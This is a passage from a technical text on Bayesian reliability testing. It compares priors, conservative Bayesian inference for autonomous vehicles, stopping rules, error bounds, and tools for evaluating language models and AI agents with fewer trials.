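| Prior | Probability that $p \geq 0.9$ before any run | After 18 successes in 20 | Straight successes needed to reach 0.95 |
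|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 28 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 0.20 | 0.46 | 18 |
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | undefined | 0.58 | undefined |
| Discounted earlier tests, Beta(20, 2) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 25 |
| Mixture, 80% Beta(20, 2) and 20% uniform | 0.53 | 0.58 | 25 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.83 | 10 |

After 18 successes in 20, none of these priors justifies acceptance at a credible level of 0.95, so the decision not to accept yet doesn't depend on which of them is used. The probability that the controller is good enough is above one half under some of them and below one half under others, so a report should give it as a range. After 28 straight successes, every prior for which the calculation works supports acceptance.

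Running the check in reverse shows how sceptical someone would have to be to reject the conclusion. With belief spread evenly on each side of $\theta$, 28 straight successes multiply the odds that the controller meets the requirement by about 182. Anyone who gave it at least a 9.5% chance beforehand should now be at least 95% sure.

More data usually brings the answers from the two priors closer together, but not when the system's success probability is exactly at the required level. After 1,800 successes in 2,000 runs, the uniform prior gives a 0.48 probability that the system meets the required level of 0.9, and the equal-weights prior gives 0.89. The gap remains because the equal-weights prior has nine times the density just above 0.9 that it has just below, and data centered on 0.9 support both sides about equally.

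### When runs are cheap

Das and Prabhakar (2022), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL\**, measured how the prior affects the cost of a test. They simulated two robots wandering at random over a square grid and checked whether, with probability at least 0.5, the first robot would reach its goal within eight steps while keeping the risk of a collision low enough. They repeated each test 50 times and reported the average number of runs:

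| Grid | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(5, 2) | Beta(2, 5) | Beta(2, 2) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.6 | 63.0 | 46.1 | 62.1 | accept |
| 6 × 6 | 9.0 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 9.0 | reject |
| 8 × 8 | 121.6 | 207.7 | 124.8 | 170.2 | accept |
| 10 × 10 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | reject |

Das and Prabhakar call the effect minor. It was minor in computing time, where the largest gap on the 8 × 8 grid was about six seconds, but Beta(5, 2) needed 71% more runs there than the uniform prior. Beta(5, 2) took longest to accept even though it leans towards acceptance, because the test stops on the Bayes factor, which leaves out the prior odds. The run counts are also coarse, because the program doubles the number of runs each time the evidence is inconclusive, so a slight shortfall in evidence can double the count.

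The experiment provides little evidence about stricter requirements. At a required success probability of 0.5, the four priors assign probabilities between 0.11 and 0.89 to the system meeting the requirement. At 0.9, the same priors would assign probabilities between 0.00005 and 0.11.

Zuliani and colleagues argue that a simple prior such as the uniform is fine in practice, since simulated runs take little computation and the evidence eventually outweighs the prior. Their results support this. They ran eight fuel-controller tests with uniform, equally weighted priors, then repeated them with priors concentrated around the right answer, and all eight verdicts stayed the same. The concentrated priors cut the total from 2,681 runs to 2,009, which saved about 27 minutes on a desktop computer. The real saving was smaller, because the researchers had located the right answer with a separate set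 of simulations that these totals leave out.

### When runs are expensive

The argument depends on the word "eventually". If each run took a day on a test track, those 672 extra runs would take almost two years. With a budget of 20 runs, the uniform prior cannot reach a posterior probability of 0.95 that the system meets a 90% requirement, whereas the Jeffreys prior gets there after 18 straight successes. The choice of prior then determines whether the system can pass at all, and calling a prior the default doesn't justify using it.

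An engineer may be able to use design reviews and experience with similar products to defend a statement such as "I am 90% confident that this fails less than once in 100 runs". The same evidence rarely supports a full distribution over $p$. Fitting a Beta prior to the statement therefore adds unjustified detail, which can determine the result when the data contain few or no failures.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

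**Conservative Bayesian inference** uses only the partial statement. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the posterior least favourable to the system. A system that passes under this prior would also pass under any of the others.

It is easier here to work with the failure probability, $q = 1-p$, so that the requirement is $q \leq b$ with $b = 1-\theta$. Suppose the assessor is willing to say only that $q$ is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $a$, where $\varepsilon$ is an engineering goal stricter than $b$. The system then succeeds $n$ times without a failure. To find the worst prior, imagine an opponent who may choose any prior that fits the statement and wants the system to look as bad as possible:

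1. The opponent has to put probability $a$ at or below $\varepsilon$ and the remaining $1-a$ above it. Anything placed between $\varepsilon$ and $b$ would count in the system's favour, so all of the $1-a$ goes above $b$.
2. The chance of $n$ straight successes, $(1-q)^n$, falls as $q$ rises. To give the good systems as little credit as possible for the clean record, the opponent puts the whole of $a$ at the highest value allowed, $q = \varepsilon$.
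3. To make the bad systems fit the record as well as possible, the opponent puts the whole of $1-a$ at the lowest value available, right next to $b$.

The worst prior is therefore two spikes, and the posterior probability that $q \leq b$ is at least

$$\frac{a(1-\varepsilon)^n}{a(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-a)(1-b)^n}.$$

Setting this equal to the credible level $c$ and solving for $n$ gives the number of straight successes needed:

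$$n = \ln\!\left(\frac{c\,(1-a)}{(1-c)\,a}\right) \Big/ \ln\!\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-b}\right).$$

An engineer who starts out 90% confident that the fuel controller fails in at most 1% of runs needs eight straight successes to be 95% confident that it fails in at most 10%. An engineer who starts out only 50% confident in the 1% bound needs 31, slightly more than the 28 needed with a uniform prior.

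The two spikes give the worst conclusion consistent with the assessor's statement alone, and using them doesn't require believing that $q$ can take only two values. The worst prior depends on the question. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the worst prior for the probability of meeting a limit differs from the worst prior for the average failure rate. An assessor who uses one in place of the other gets an answer that is too optimistic.

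*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that conservative inference belongs to robust Bayesian analysis, the study of how conclusions change with the prior and other inputs. A full robust analysis finds both the best and the worst posterior and examines the gap between them, while conservative inference checks only whether the worst is acceptable. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) applies conservative inference without assuming that runs are independent.

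The uniform prior looks much less cautious by this standard. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) considered software that must have a probability of about 0.99 of handling its next 46 tasks without a failure. With a uniform prior, this requires 4,602 earlier successes in a row. They then kept only the total probability that the uniform prior gives to each of three ranges of $q$, and assumed the worst-case spread within those ranges. The requirement rose to between 39,294 and 46,861, depending on where they drew the boundaries. An assessor who chose the uniform prior for convenience would be relying on its even spread in place of about nine-tenths of the successes required in the worst case.

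### Autonomous vehicles

Zhao and colleagues applied conservative inference to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial and a fatal accident as a failure. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) contains the first version of the calculation. It finds how many miles without a fatal accident would give 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. The assumed engineering goal is 100 times stricter than the human rate.

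The conservative method requires 69 million miles of testing with 90% prior confidence that the cars meet the goal, and 476 million with 10%. A widely cited RAND Corporation study, which used classical statistics and no prior, found that 275 million miles were needed, and a uniform prior gives practically the same figure. By the formula above, being conservative about the shape of the prior therefore reduces the testing needed relative to RAND's figure whenever the prior confidence is higher than about 49%, provided that there is good evidence for that confidence.

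The result then depends almost entirely on the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this figure could come from simulation and from separate safety systems, such as a simple mechanism that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. They add that it should be moderated in light of how similarly verified systems have performed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, recommend formal methods for eliciting expert judgement, and accept that the evidence may not identify one correct value. In that case, an assessor should repeat the calculation with the other defensible values.

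If the assessor has 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$ and says nothing about lower rates, no number of failure-free miles can support a claim stricter than $\varepsilon$, because the worst prior consistent with that belief gives rates below $\varepsilon$ no probability.

### What one failure does

After a death on the road, good systems fit the data best if they sometimes fail, so the worst prior now has its favourable spike closer to $q = 0$, where a death is least likely. If $q = 0$ is allowed, one death reduces the spike's probability to zero, and no later record can restore confidence. The assessor therefore has to set a minimum for $q$, a failure rate that no real car could beat. Zhao and colleagues use one death in $10^{15}$ miles, reasoning that a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect.

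Their formula gives these totals for the same claim, equal to human drivers at 95% confidence:

| Prior | Miles needed with no deaths | Total miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative, 90% prior confidence | 69 million | 1,555 million |
| Conservative, 10% prior confidence | 476 million | 1,958 million |
| Uniform | 275 million | 435 million |
| Jeffreys | 176 million | 358 million |

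The conservative method with 90% confidence needs the fewest miles before any death, but more than three times the uniform prior's total after one death. Much of those extra miles come from the floor. Raising the floor to one death in $10^{12}$ miles, still 10,000 times better than human drivers, cuts the total from 1,555 million miles to 921 million, but few people could say which floor is right.

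A fair objection is that nobody would put 90% of their belief on a rate of one death in $10^{15}$ miles. Salako and Muhammad reply that the stated evidence only has to leave this belief possible, and the assessor need not hold it. If the result seems absurdly pessimistic, the remedy is to find evidence for a fuller statement, such as one about how likely the rate is to lie close to the floor.

They also show that a detailed failure record can make the result worse. Their example is a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the log records only that one failure occurred, a finite number of further successes restores 95% confidence. If the log also records the type of failure, and the assessor has set a floor only for the two types combined, the worst prior can give good monitors no chance of failing in that way. Confidence then stays at zero however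 many successes follow. With a separate floor for each type, a finite number of successes is again enough. An assessor who ignored the failure types to simplify the calculation would have reached a more optimistic conclusion without noticing.

### Earlier miles of doubtful relevance

With the conservative approach, an assessor can also avoid choosing a discount for old tests. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, enough to support the claim there, and that the company wants to operate it in another. The assessor states only how confident they are that the second city is no more dangerous for the car than the first.

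If that confidence is 100%, the old miles count in full and the car needs no more testing. At 99% it needs another 19 million clean miles in the new city, and at 80% it needs more than 170 million, well over twice what the first city required. The requirement is this large, despite the clean record and the assessor's favourable opinion, because the 90% confidence in the engineering goal applies only to the first city. At 80%, the worst prior includes a 20% chance that the car is almost perfect in the first city and slightly too dangerous in the second, and clean miles in the first city are not evidence against that possibility. Beyond a certain point, extra clean miles there even increase the number needed in the second city, because they make that possibility more probable.

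## Deciding when to stop

Every run produces a new posterior, so the tester needs a rule for which posteriors justify ending the test. The posterior depends only on the prior and the counts of successes and failures, so the rule doesn't change it. But the rule affects how many runs the test takes and how often the verdict is wrong, which the next section covers.

### The posterior-threshold rule

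The most direct rule uses the probability that the system meets the requirement. The tester picks a credible level $c$ and a maximum number of trials, and then:

1. runs one trial and adds the result to $s$ or $f$;
2. calculates $\Pr(p\geq\theta) = 1 - I_\theta(\alpha+s,\;\beta+f)$;
3. accepts the system if this is at least $c$, and rejects it if it is at most $1-c$;
4. otherwise returns to step 1, or reports "undecided" if no trials remain.

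Belzner and Gabor (2017), in *Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty*, used this rule with a uniform prior, $\theta = 0.9$ and $c = 0.95$. They simulated a robot following a plan of ten moves across a grid with obstacles, and a run succeeded if the robot hit fewer than three. Some moves went in the wrong direction, and the robot had only ten observations of how often that happened. To include this uncertainty in the pass and fail counts, the program drew the moves' failure rate from its posterior before each run. When Belzner and Gabor used a single best estimate of the failure rate instead, false acceptances rose above the intended 5% limit.

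The same rule appears in work on language models, where developers sample several answers to one question and keep the most common one. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that computes a Beta posterior from the counts of the two leading answers. The method stops sampling when the posterior probability that the leader will stay ahead is high enough, or when the budget runs out.

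### The Bayes-factor rule

The Bayes factor, $B$, is the number by which the data have multiplied the odds that the system meets the requirement. Write $\pi = 1 - I_\theta(\alpha,\beta)$ for the prior probability that it does. The posterior odds are $(1-I)/I$, where $I = I_\theta(\alpha+s,\;\beta+f)$, and dividing them by the prior odds $\pi/(1-\pi)$ gives

$$B = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\left(\frac{1}{I_\theta(\alpha+s,\;\beta+f)} - 1\right).$$

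For 18 successes in 20 runs with a uniform prior and $\theta = 0.9$, this is $9 \times (1/0.648 - 1)$, the same 4.9 as before. (The formula printed by Jha and colleagues omits the factor for the prior odds, but their run counts fit the version that includes it.)

The tester picks a threshold $T$ greater than 1 and a maximum number of trials, and then:

1. runs one trial and updates the counts;
2. calculates $B$;
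3. accepts if $B > T$, and rejects if $B < 1/T$;
4. otherwise returns to step 1, or reports "undecided" if no trials remain.

Jeffreys, who proposed the Bayes factor as a measure of evidence, regarded a value above 100 as decisive. If the prior odds are even, $T = 19$ corresponds to $c = 0.95$, because a probability of 0.95 equals odds of 19 to 1.

### The boundaries for a 90% requirement

Both rules depend only on the counts, so a tester can work out every stopping point before the first run. The table lists these points for $\theta = 0.9$ and a uniform prior. A success can only bring the tester closer to accepting and a failure closer to rejecting, so for each number of failures the table needs two entries per rule: the trial at which the tester accepts with that many failures in total, and the latest trial at which reaching that many failures leads to rejection.

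| Failures so far | Posterior threshold, $c = 0.95$: accept at trial | Reject if the latest failure came by trial | Bayes factor, $T = 19$: accept at trial | Reject if the latest failure came by trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | – | 10 | – |
| 1 | 45 | 2 | 22 | never |
| 2 | 60 | 7 | 34 | 3 |
| 3 | 75 | 13 | 45 | 7 |
| 4 | 88 | 19 | 56 | 11 |
| 5 | 102 | 26 | 67 | 16 |

With the posterior-threshold rule, a controller that never fails is accepted after 28 runs. A failure in either of the first two runs leads to rejection, while a single failure soon after that postpones acceptance to run 45. Rejecting so early is harsh, since a controller with $p = 0.95$ has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in two runs. With the Bayes-factor rule, a single failure never leads to rejection, and a controller is accepted after ten straight successes.

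The two rules differ only because the uniform prior puts the odds that the controller is good enough at 1 to 9. The data have to multiply those odds by 171 to bring them to 19 to 1, so the posterior-threshold rule accepts when $B$ reaches 171, while the Bayes-factor rule accepts when $B$ passes 19. For the posterior-threshold rule to reject, the odds only have to fall from 1/9 to 1/19, which happens once $B$ drops to 0.47. The Bayes-factor rule doesn't reject until $B$ drops to 0.053. After ten straight successes $B$ is 19.7, so the Bayes-factor rule accepts, although under the uniform prior the probability that the controller is good enough is only 0.69.

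With a stopping rule, the order of the results matters. The two sequences described earlier both have 18 successes in 20 runs. If the failures come at runs 7 and 15, neither rule has stopped testing by run 20. If they come at runs 1 and 2, the posterior-threshold rule rejects the system after the first run and the Bayes-factor rule after the second, so testing ends before any success.

### Strict requirements break both rules

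A uniform prior gives $p \geq 0.99$ a probability of 0.01. That is already below 0.05, so a tester using the posterior-threshold rule with $c = 0.95$ would reject the system before running it. Checking only after each run doesn't help, because one success raises the probability only to 0.02 and the tester would still reject the system. Under the same prior and rule, the tester would reject the system before the first run for any $\theta$ of 0.95 or higher. A minimum number of trials or a separate, lower threshold for rejection avoids this problem, but a prior that the tester can defend is a better solution.

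The Bayes-factor rule errs in the opposite direction. With a uniform prior and no failures, the formula simplifies to a sum:

$$B = 1 + \frac{1}{\theta} + \frac{1}{\theta^2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{\theta^{n}}.$$

Every term is at least 1, so $B$ is at least $n+1$. With $T = 100$, 100 successes in a row are therefore enough to accept any requirement $\theta$ below 1.

Jha and colleagues tested whether a model of a protein cycle in yeast had a success probability $p$ of at least $\theta = 0.9999$, and accepted that it did after 99 runs without a failure. Under the uniform prior, the posterior probability that $p \geq 0.9999$ was then about 1%, because the prior odds were 1 to 9,999 and the data raised them by a factor of about 100. A system with $p = 0.99$ fails a hundred times as often as the requirement allows, but it has a 37% chance of completing 99 runs without a failure. The posterior-threshold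 rule would have needed 29,955 straight successes, assuming the tester had kept it from rejecting the requirement before the first run.

Using the Bayes factor with a uniform prior amounts to giving the system an even prior chance of meeting the requirement, however strict the requirement is. If the tester has good grounds for a particular prior, the posterior-threshold rule with that prior reflects their beliefs more accurately. The Bayes factor is more useful in a report whose readers disagree about the prior odds, since each reader can multiply their own prior odds by it.

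### The fuel-controller tests

Zuliani and colleagues ran the Bayes-factor rule on the fuel controller with $T = 1000$. They prove that, with this $T$, the error probability averaged over the prior is at most 0.001. They made the sensors fail at four rates and tested each version against two requirements. The table gives the verdict and the number of runs, first with uniform priors and then, in brackets, with priors concentrated around the true value.

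| Average seconds between faults in the three sensors | Estimated $p$ | $\theta = 0.9$ | $\theta = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 8 | 0.36 | reject, 8 (8) | reject, 2 (2) |
| 10, 8, 9 | 0.85 | reject, 710 (255) | reject, 8 (8) |
| 20, 10, 20 | 0.98 | accept, 44 (39) | reject, 1,626 (1,463) |
| 30, 30, 30 | above 0.99 | accept, 44 (33) | accept, 239 (201) |

The tests took from 2 to 1,626 runs, and the distance between $p$ and $\theta$ explains most of that range. In the two longest tests, a controller fell slightly short of the requirement (0.85 against 0.9, and 0.98 against 0.99). The shortest test took two runs, both of which must have failed, since one failure and one success would not have been enough for rejection. Three tests took 44 or 239 runs, the smallest numbers with which a uniform prior allows acceptance at these two requirements, so none of the three can have included a failure.

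The concentrated priors shortened five of the eight tests, saving 672 runs. The test of $p \approx 0.85$ against $\theta = 0.9$ accounted for 455 of those runs. The three shortest tests didn't change, and the longest became only 10% shorter.

### The interval-width rule

Sometimes the tester wants to know how reliable a system is, with no particular requirement in mind. Zuliani and colleagues introduced a rule for this, which stops when the posterior is concentrated enough. The tester picks a half-width $\delta$ and a credible level $c$, and then:

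1. runs one trial and updates the counts;
2. calculates the posterior mean $\hat p$ and takes the interval from $\hat p - \delta$ to $\hat p + \delta$, sliding it back inside the range from 0 to 1 if it sticks out at either end;
3. calculates the posterior probability that $p$ lies in the interval, which is a difference between two values of the Beta distribution function;
4. stops and reports the interval if that probability exceeds $c$, and otherwise returns to step 1.

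Zuliani and colleagues prove that this rule stops with probability one. How long it takes depends mainly on $p$. For large samples the number of runs is about

$$n \approx \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2},$$

where $z$ is 2.576 for a credible level of 0.99. The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$ and shrinks towards 0 at either end, so very reliable and very unreliable systems are quick to measure.

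For comparison, they used a sample size from the **Chernoff-Hoeffding bound**, which limits how far an observed rate is likely to stray from $p$, whatever $p$ is. It gives a number of runs that the tester can fix in advance, $\ln(1/(1-c))/(2\delta^2)$. At a credible level of 0.99, the counts were:

| Fuel controller | Runs for ±0.05 | Runs for ±0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $p \approx 0.36$ | 606 | 15,205 |
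| $p \approx 0.85$ | 286 | 8,331 |
| $p \approx 0.98$ | 112 | 1,121 |
| $p$ above 0.99 | 43 | 227 |
| Chernoff-Hoeffding, any $p$ | 922 | 23,026 |

The interval-width rule needed about a hundredth of the fixed sample for the most reliable controller and two thirds of it for the least reliable. Zuliani and colleagues also simulated coins with known success probabilities, and the rule reduced the sample least for a fair coin. For ±0.01, it took 16,582 tosses on average, 28% fewer than the fixed sample. For ±0.001 at a credible level of 0.99999, it took 4.9 million tosses instead of 5.8 million, or 15% fewer.

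The comparison uses a Chernoff-Hoeffding formula that covers errors in one direction only, which gives 23,026 runs. Covering errors in both directions would take 26,492 runs, so the comparison slightly understates how many runs the interval-width rule saves. However, the Chernoff-Hoeffding guarantee holds for every $p$, while the Bayesian interval's 99% probability depends on the prior.

The rule is a poor way to decide whether a system meets a requirement. Testers needed eight runs to reject the controller with $p \approx 0.36$ against a 90% requirement, but 15,205 runs to measure its success probability to within 0.01. A tester measuring a controller with $p = 0.9$ to within 0.05, at a credible level of 0.95, would stop after roughly 140 runs with an interval from about 0.85 to 0.95, and still not know whether the controller met the requirement.

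### Optstop and language models

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) applies the interval-width idea to tests of language models. Testers usually ask the model every question the same number of times. Pilditch's program, optstop, which the UK AI Security Institute released, ends a test early once the 97% credible interval for the model's average score is narrower than 0.05. As a fallback, it also ends the test when further trials barely narrow the interval.

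Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score (pass or fail, graded and continuous) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 2,000 planned trials, from 200 questions asked ten times each. All the trials ran, and optstop recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the shortened test with the full one on the same data. Stopping early would have removed between 57% and 97% of the trials, and between 59% and 84% where the score was pass or fail. The average score differed from the full result by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.022 in the worst case.

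These savings are larger than a single Beta posterior would allow. With a success rate near one half, a 97% interval narrower than 0.05 needs almost 1,900 trials, but optstop stopped that test after about 800. Optstop uses a Beta posterior only for repeated attempts at one question. For the overall score, it gives each question its own success probability and averages over the questions asked. Questions that the model always or never answers correctly then add little uncertainty, which may account for much of the saving, though the fallback could also have contributed. Pilditch also reports simulations in which this model's intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time, when they should have done so 94% of the time.

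Narrow intervals are most misleading when successes are rare. Suppose a tester uses a uniform prior and the model fails every time. The 97% highest-density interval becomes narrower than 0.05 after 68 failures, but a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has an even chance of failing 68 times in a row. If the task is dangerous, those rare successes are what the tester most needs to find. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with 0.05. In this example, the tester would have to continue to 348 straight failures, and the chance of missing a model with a 1% success rate would fall to 3%. The lowest success rate among the nine settings was about 5%, so none of them triggered this safeguard, and the headline savings don't account for the extra attempts it requires. Pilditch tested it separately.

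### Weighing the cost of another trial

In the rules so far, the tester picks a threshold by convention. A cost-based rule derives the stopping points from the costs of mistakes and trials. Let a false acceptance cost $a$, a false rejection cost $r$ and each trial cost $k$, all in the same units, and let $N$ be the maximum number of trials. Let $Q$ be the posterior probability that $p \geq \theta$. If the tester stops now, the expected cost is $a(1-Q)$ for accepting and $rQ$ for rejecting, so accepting costs no more than rejecting when $Q \geq a/(a+r)$. A threshold of 0.95 is appropriate when a false acceptance costs 19 times as much as a false rejection.

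Whether to stop at all depends on what the tester would do after the next trial, which depends on the trial after that. **Backward induction** solves this by starting at the end:

1. For every pair of counts with $s + f = N$, no trials remain, so the expected cost $V(s,f)$ is the smaller of $a(1-Q)$ and $rQ$.
2. For every pair with $s + f = N-1$, calculate the cost of running one more trial, $k + \hat p\,V(s+1,f) + (1-\hat p)\,V(s,f+1)$, where $\hat p$ is the posterior mean and so the chance that the next trial succeeds.
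3. Set $V(s,f)$ to the smallest of the three costs (accept, reject or continue) and record which one it was.
4. Repeat for $N-2$, $N-3$ and so on, back to the start.

The tester then has a table with the best action for every possible pair of counts. With $N = 200$, the table has 20,301 entries, which a computer fills almost instantly.

Suppose the requirement is a 90% success probability, the prior is uniform, at most 15 trials are allowed, and either mistake carries a loss equal to 1,000 runs. After any failure, $Q$, the posterior probability that the controller meets the requirement, can't rise above 0.485 within the 15 trials. Accepting would then always have a higher expected loss than rejecting, so the tester should reject at once and save the remaining runs. After 14 straight successes, the expected loss is 205.9 runs for accepting immediately and 205.0 for running the last trial,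 so the last trial is just worth running. The best plan is to accept after 15 straight successes and reject at the first failure. Its expected loss is 64 runs, including an average of 3.3 runs of testing, compared with 100 for rejecting without a test. If a mistake carried a loss of only 50 runs, the best plan would be to reject the controller without testing it.

The plan accepts with $Q$ at 0.81, rather than a stricter value such as 0.95, because the two mistakes count as equally bad. The result also depends on the maximum $N$, and a larger $N$ would leave room to recover from a failure.

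Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, worked out the exact version for medical trials that compare two treatments. Their simulations show what happens when the losses don't match the verdict the tester has to give. Their basic rule rewarded choosing the better treatment but didn't account for how strong the evidence had to be. A separate requirement allowed them to declare the new treatment superior only if the posterior probability of superiority was above 0.975. The rule stopped after 14 to 26 patients per group, compared with 42 to 100 for other designs. But when the new treatment raised the success rate from 30% to 55%, the rule led to a declaration of superiority in only 18% of trials, compared with 95% for a fixed sample of 100 patients per group.

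Building the 0.975 requirement into the losses raised that figure to 70%, with an average of 24 patients per group. It also raised the share of trials in which a useless treatment was declared superior, from about 3% to between 12% and 14%. The rule minimised expected loss, and nothing in the losses limited that kind of mistake. A tester who has promised a particular error rate needs to check that the rule meets that rate before using it.

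### When the budget runs out

Jha and colleagues prove that the Bayes-factor rule eventually stops with probability one, but if $p$ is close to $\theta$, a tester with only 100 runs may run out before it does. Every test therefore needs a maximum number of trials, and a third possible result for tests that reach it.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) builds this result into software for testing AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. The software reports a pass if the whole 95% confidence interval for the success rate is at or above $\theta$, a fail if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The interval is Wilson's, a standard approximation that uses no prior. Suppose $\theta = 0.85$ and an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. The lower limit of the interval is 0.79 after 50 runs, 0.83 after 100 and 0.851 after 200, so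 the result is inconclusive at 50 and 100 runs and a pass at 200. A set of tests fails if any test fails and passes only if every test passes. Otherwise the set is inconclusive, which prevents a team from counting an unfinished test as a success.

The Wilson interval is meant for a single look at the data. A tester who checks it after every run needs a confidence sequence or a sequential test instead, and AgentAssay offers Wald's sequential test. Bhardwaj reports that Wald's test cut the number of trials by 78%, from 100 to 22. But every agent in that experiment passed every trial, so 22 is the minimum for Wald's test with those settings, and an agent near the boundary would need more trials. With reference rates of 0.9 and 0.8, a 5% limit on wrongly failing a good agent and a 10% limit on wrongly passing a bad one, Wald's approximation gives an average of about 54 trials for an agent at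 either rate. AgentAssay also has a Bayesian check for whether a new version is worse than the old one, which compares two Beta posteriors and again returns one of three results.

An "undecided" report should include the posterior, because posteriors can differ widely between undecided tests. Suppose the fuel controller reaches a limit of 100 runs with 93 successes. With a uniform prior, the probability that it meets the 90% requirement is 0.80, and the 95% credible interval for $p$ runs from 0.86 to 0.97. That may be good enough for someone choosing between this controller and a worse one, but it should not be for someone who promised to ship only if that probability reached 0.95. Lowering the threshold after seeing the result would make the promise meaningless. The tester should decide in advance what happens to an undecided system, for instance that the old controller stays in use.

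The posterior also helps the tester decide whether to do more runs. The controller above would be accepted after 28 more successes in a row, which has a 13% chance under the beta-binomial forecast. A longer extension would allow another failure or two, and the tester can calculate its chance of ending in a verdict the same way.

Testers can also make this forecast during a test and stop early if a verdict within the budget has become unlikely. Clinical researchers use such forecasts to stop trials that already have enough data. Sokolova and colleagues describe a cancer trial, CALGB 49907, that stopped enrolling at 633 of a possible 1,800 patients because of such a forecast.

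## Finding out how often the rule is wrong

Any stopping rule sometimes gives the wrong verdict. How often it does so depends on which systems the tester uses it on.

The rule's **average error** is the share of wrong verdicts when a tester runs it once on each of thousands of different fuel controllers, whose success probabilities are spread exactly as the prior describes. Its **error at a fixed p** is the share of wrong verdicts when thousands of testers each run it from scratch on the same controller, whose success probability is p.

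Bayesian guarantees hold on average over controllers whose success probabilities follow the prior. Someone about to ship one particular controller usually cares about the error rate at a fixed $p$, which can be very different. Take the posterior-threshold rule with a 90% requirement, a uniform prior and $c = 0.95$. It rejects after a failure in either of the first two runs, so a controller with $p = 0.95$, which comfortably meets the requirement, is rejected within two runs $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$ of the time. That is already almost twice the 5% error rate a reader might expect from the credible level.

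### What the credible level guarantees

Suppose each system's $p$ comes from the prior, and the tester accepts a system only when the posterior probability that $p \geq \theta$ is at least the credible level $c$. Then at most a fraction $1-c$ of the accepted systems have $p < \theta$, whatever the stopping rule.

In the proof, $x$ is a full record of results that leads the tester to stop and accept, such as 28 successes in a row.

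1. Given $x$, the probability that the system is bad is at most $1-c$, because the tester accepts only on records with that property. Learning that the tester stopped at $x$ doesn't change this probability, since the record already determines that the tester stopped there.
2. Adding up over all such records gives
$$\Pr(\text{bad and accepted}) = \sum_x \Pr(x)\Pr(\text{bad}\mid x) \leq (1-c)\sum_x \Pr(x) = (1-c)\Pr(\text{accepted}).$$
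3. Dividing by $\Pr(\text{accepted})$ gives the result.

The same argument shows that at most $1-c$ of the rejected systems are good. This holds even if the tester stops out of boredom or for lack of money, as long as the decision to stop depends only on the results so far and on things that carry no information about $p$. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2020) call this property **calibration** and prove it in much more general settings in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*.

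Calibration limits the share of verdicts that are wrong, but the tester can still reject a larger share of the good systems. In a workshop with uniformly spread $p$, the posterior-threshold rule rejects two-thirds of all controllers within the first two runs. Only 1.45% of the rejected controllers are good, well inside the 5% limit. But only a tenth of the workshop's controllers are good, so these rejections include 9.7% of the good ones.

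### The 1/T bound

Zuliani and colleagues prove that, under the Bayes-factor rule, the probability of accepting a bad system, or of rejecting a good one, is at most $1/T$. This guarantee is conditional on the kind of system, not on the verdict.

Write $\Pr(x \mid \text{bad})$ for the probability of a record $x$ when nature draws $p$ from the part of the prior below $\theta$, and $\Pr(x \mid \text{good})$ for the part at or above it. The Bayes factor is the ratio $\Pr(x \mid \text{good})/\Pr(x \mid \text{bad})$. The rule accepts only if this ratio exceeds $T$, so every accepting record satisfies

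$$\Pr(x \mid \text{bad}) < \frac{1}{T}\Pr(x \mid \text{good}).$$

Summing over all the accepting records gives

$$\Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{bad}) < \frac{1}{T}\Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{good}) \leq \frac{1}{T}.$$

Swapping "good" and "bad" gives the bound for false rejection. (The printed proof considers only records of one length $n$. The sum has to run over every record at which the rule can stop, whatever its length, as it does here.)

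Zuliani and colleagues point out that the bound doesn't depend on the prior. That is true of the number $1/T$, but the formula averages over bad systems, weighted by the prior. With a uniform prior and $\theta = 0.9$, a typical bad system has a success probability of 0.45, which makes it easy to reject.

For the fuel-controller tests, the stated bound is 0.001. With a 99% requirement, the rule accepts after 239 straight successes. A controller with $p = 0.989$ falls just short of the requirement but completes 239 runs without a failure 7.1% of the time, so its chance of false acceptance is at least 71 times the bound.

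### The bound for the interval-width rule

Zuliani and colleagues extend the result to the interval-width rule, which stops when an interval of half-width $\delta$ around the posterior mean has posterior probability above $c$. They treat "$p$ lies in the reported interval" as a hypothesis, apply the $1/T$ bound to it, and get an error probability of at most

$$\frac{(1-c)\,\pi_0}{c\,(1-\pi_0)},$$

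where $\pi_0$ is the prior probability of the interval. With a uniform prior, $\delta = 0.05$ and $c = 0.99$, this is 0.0011.

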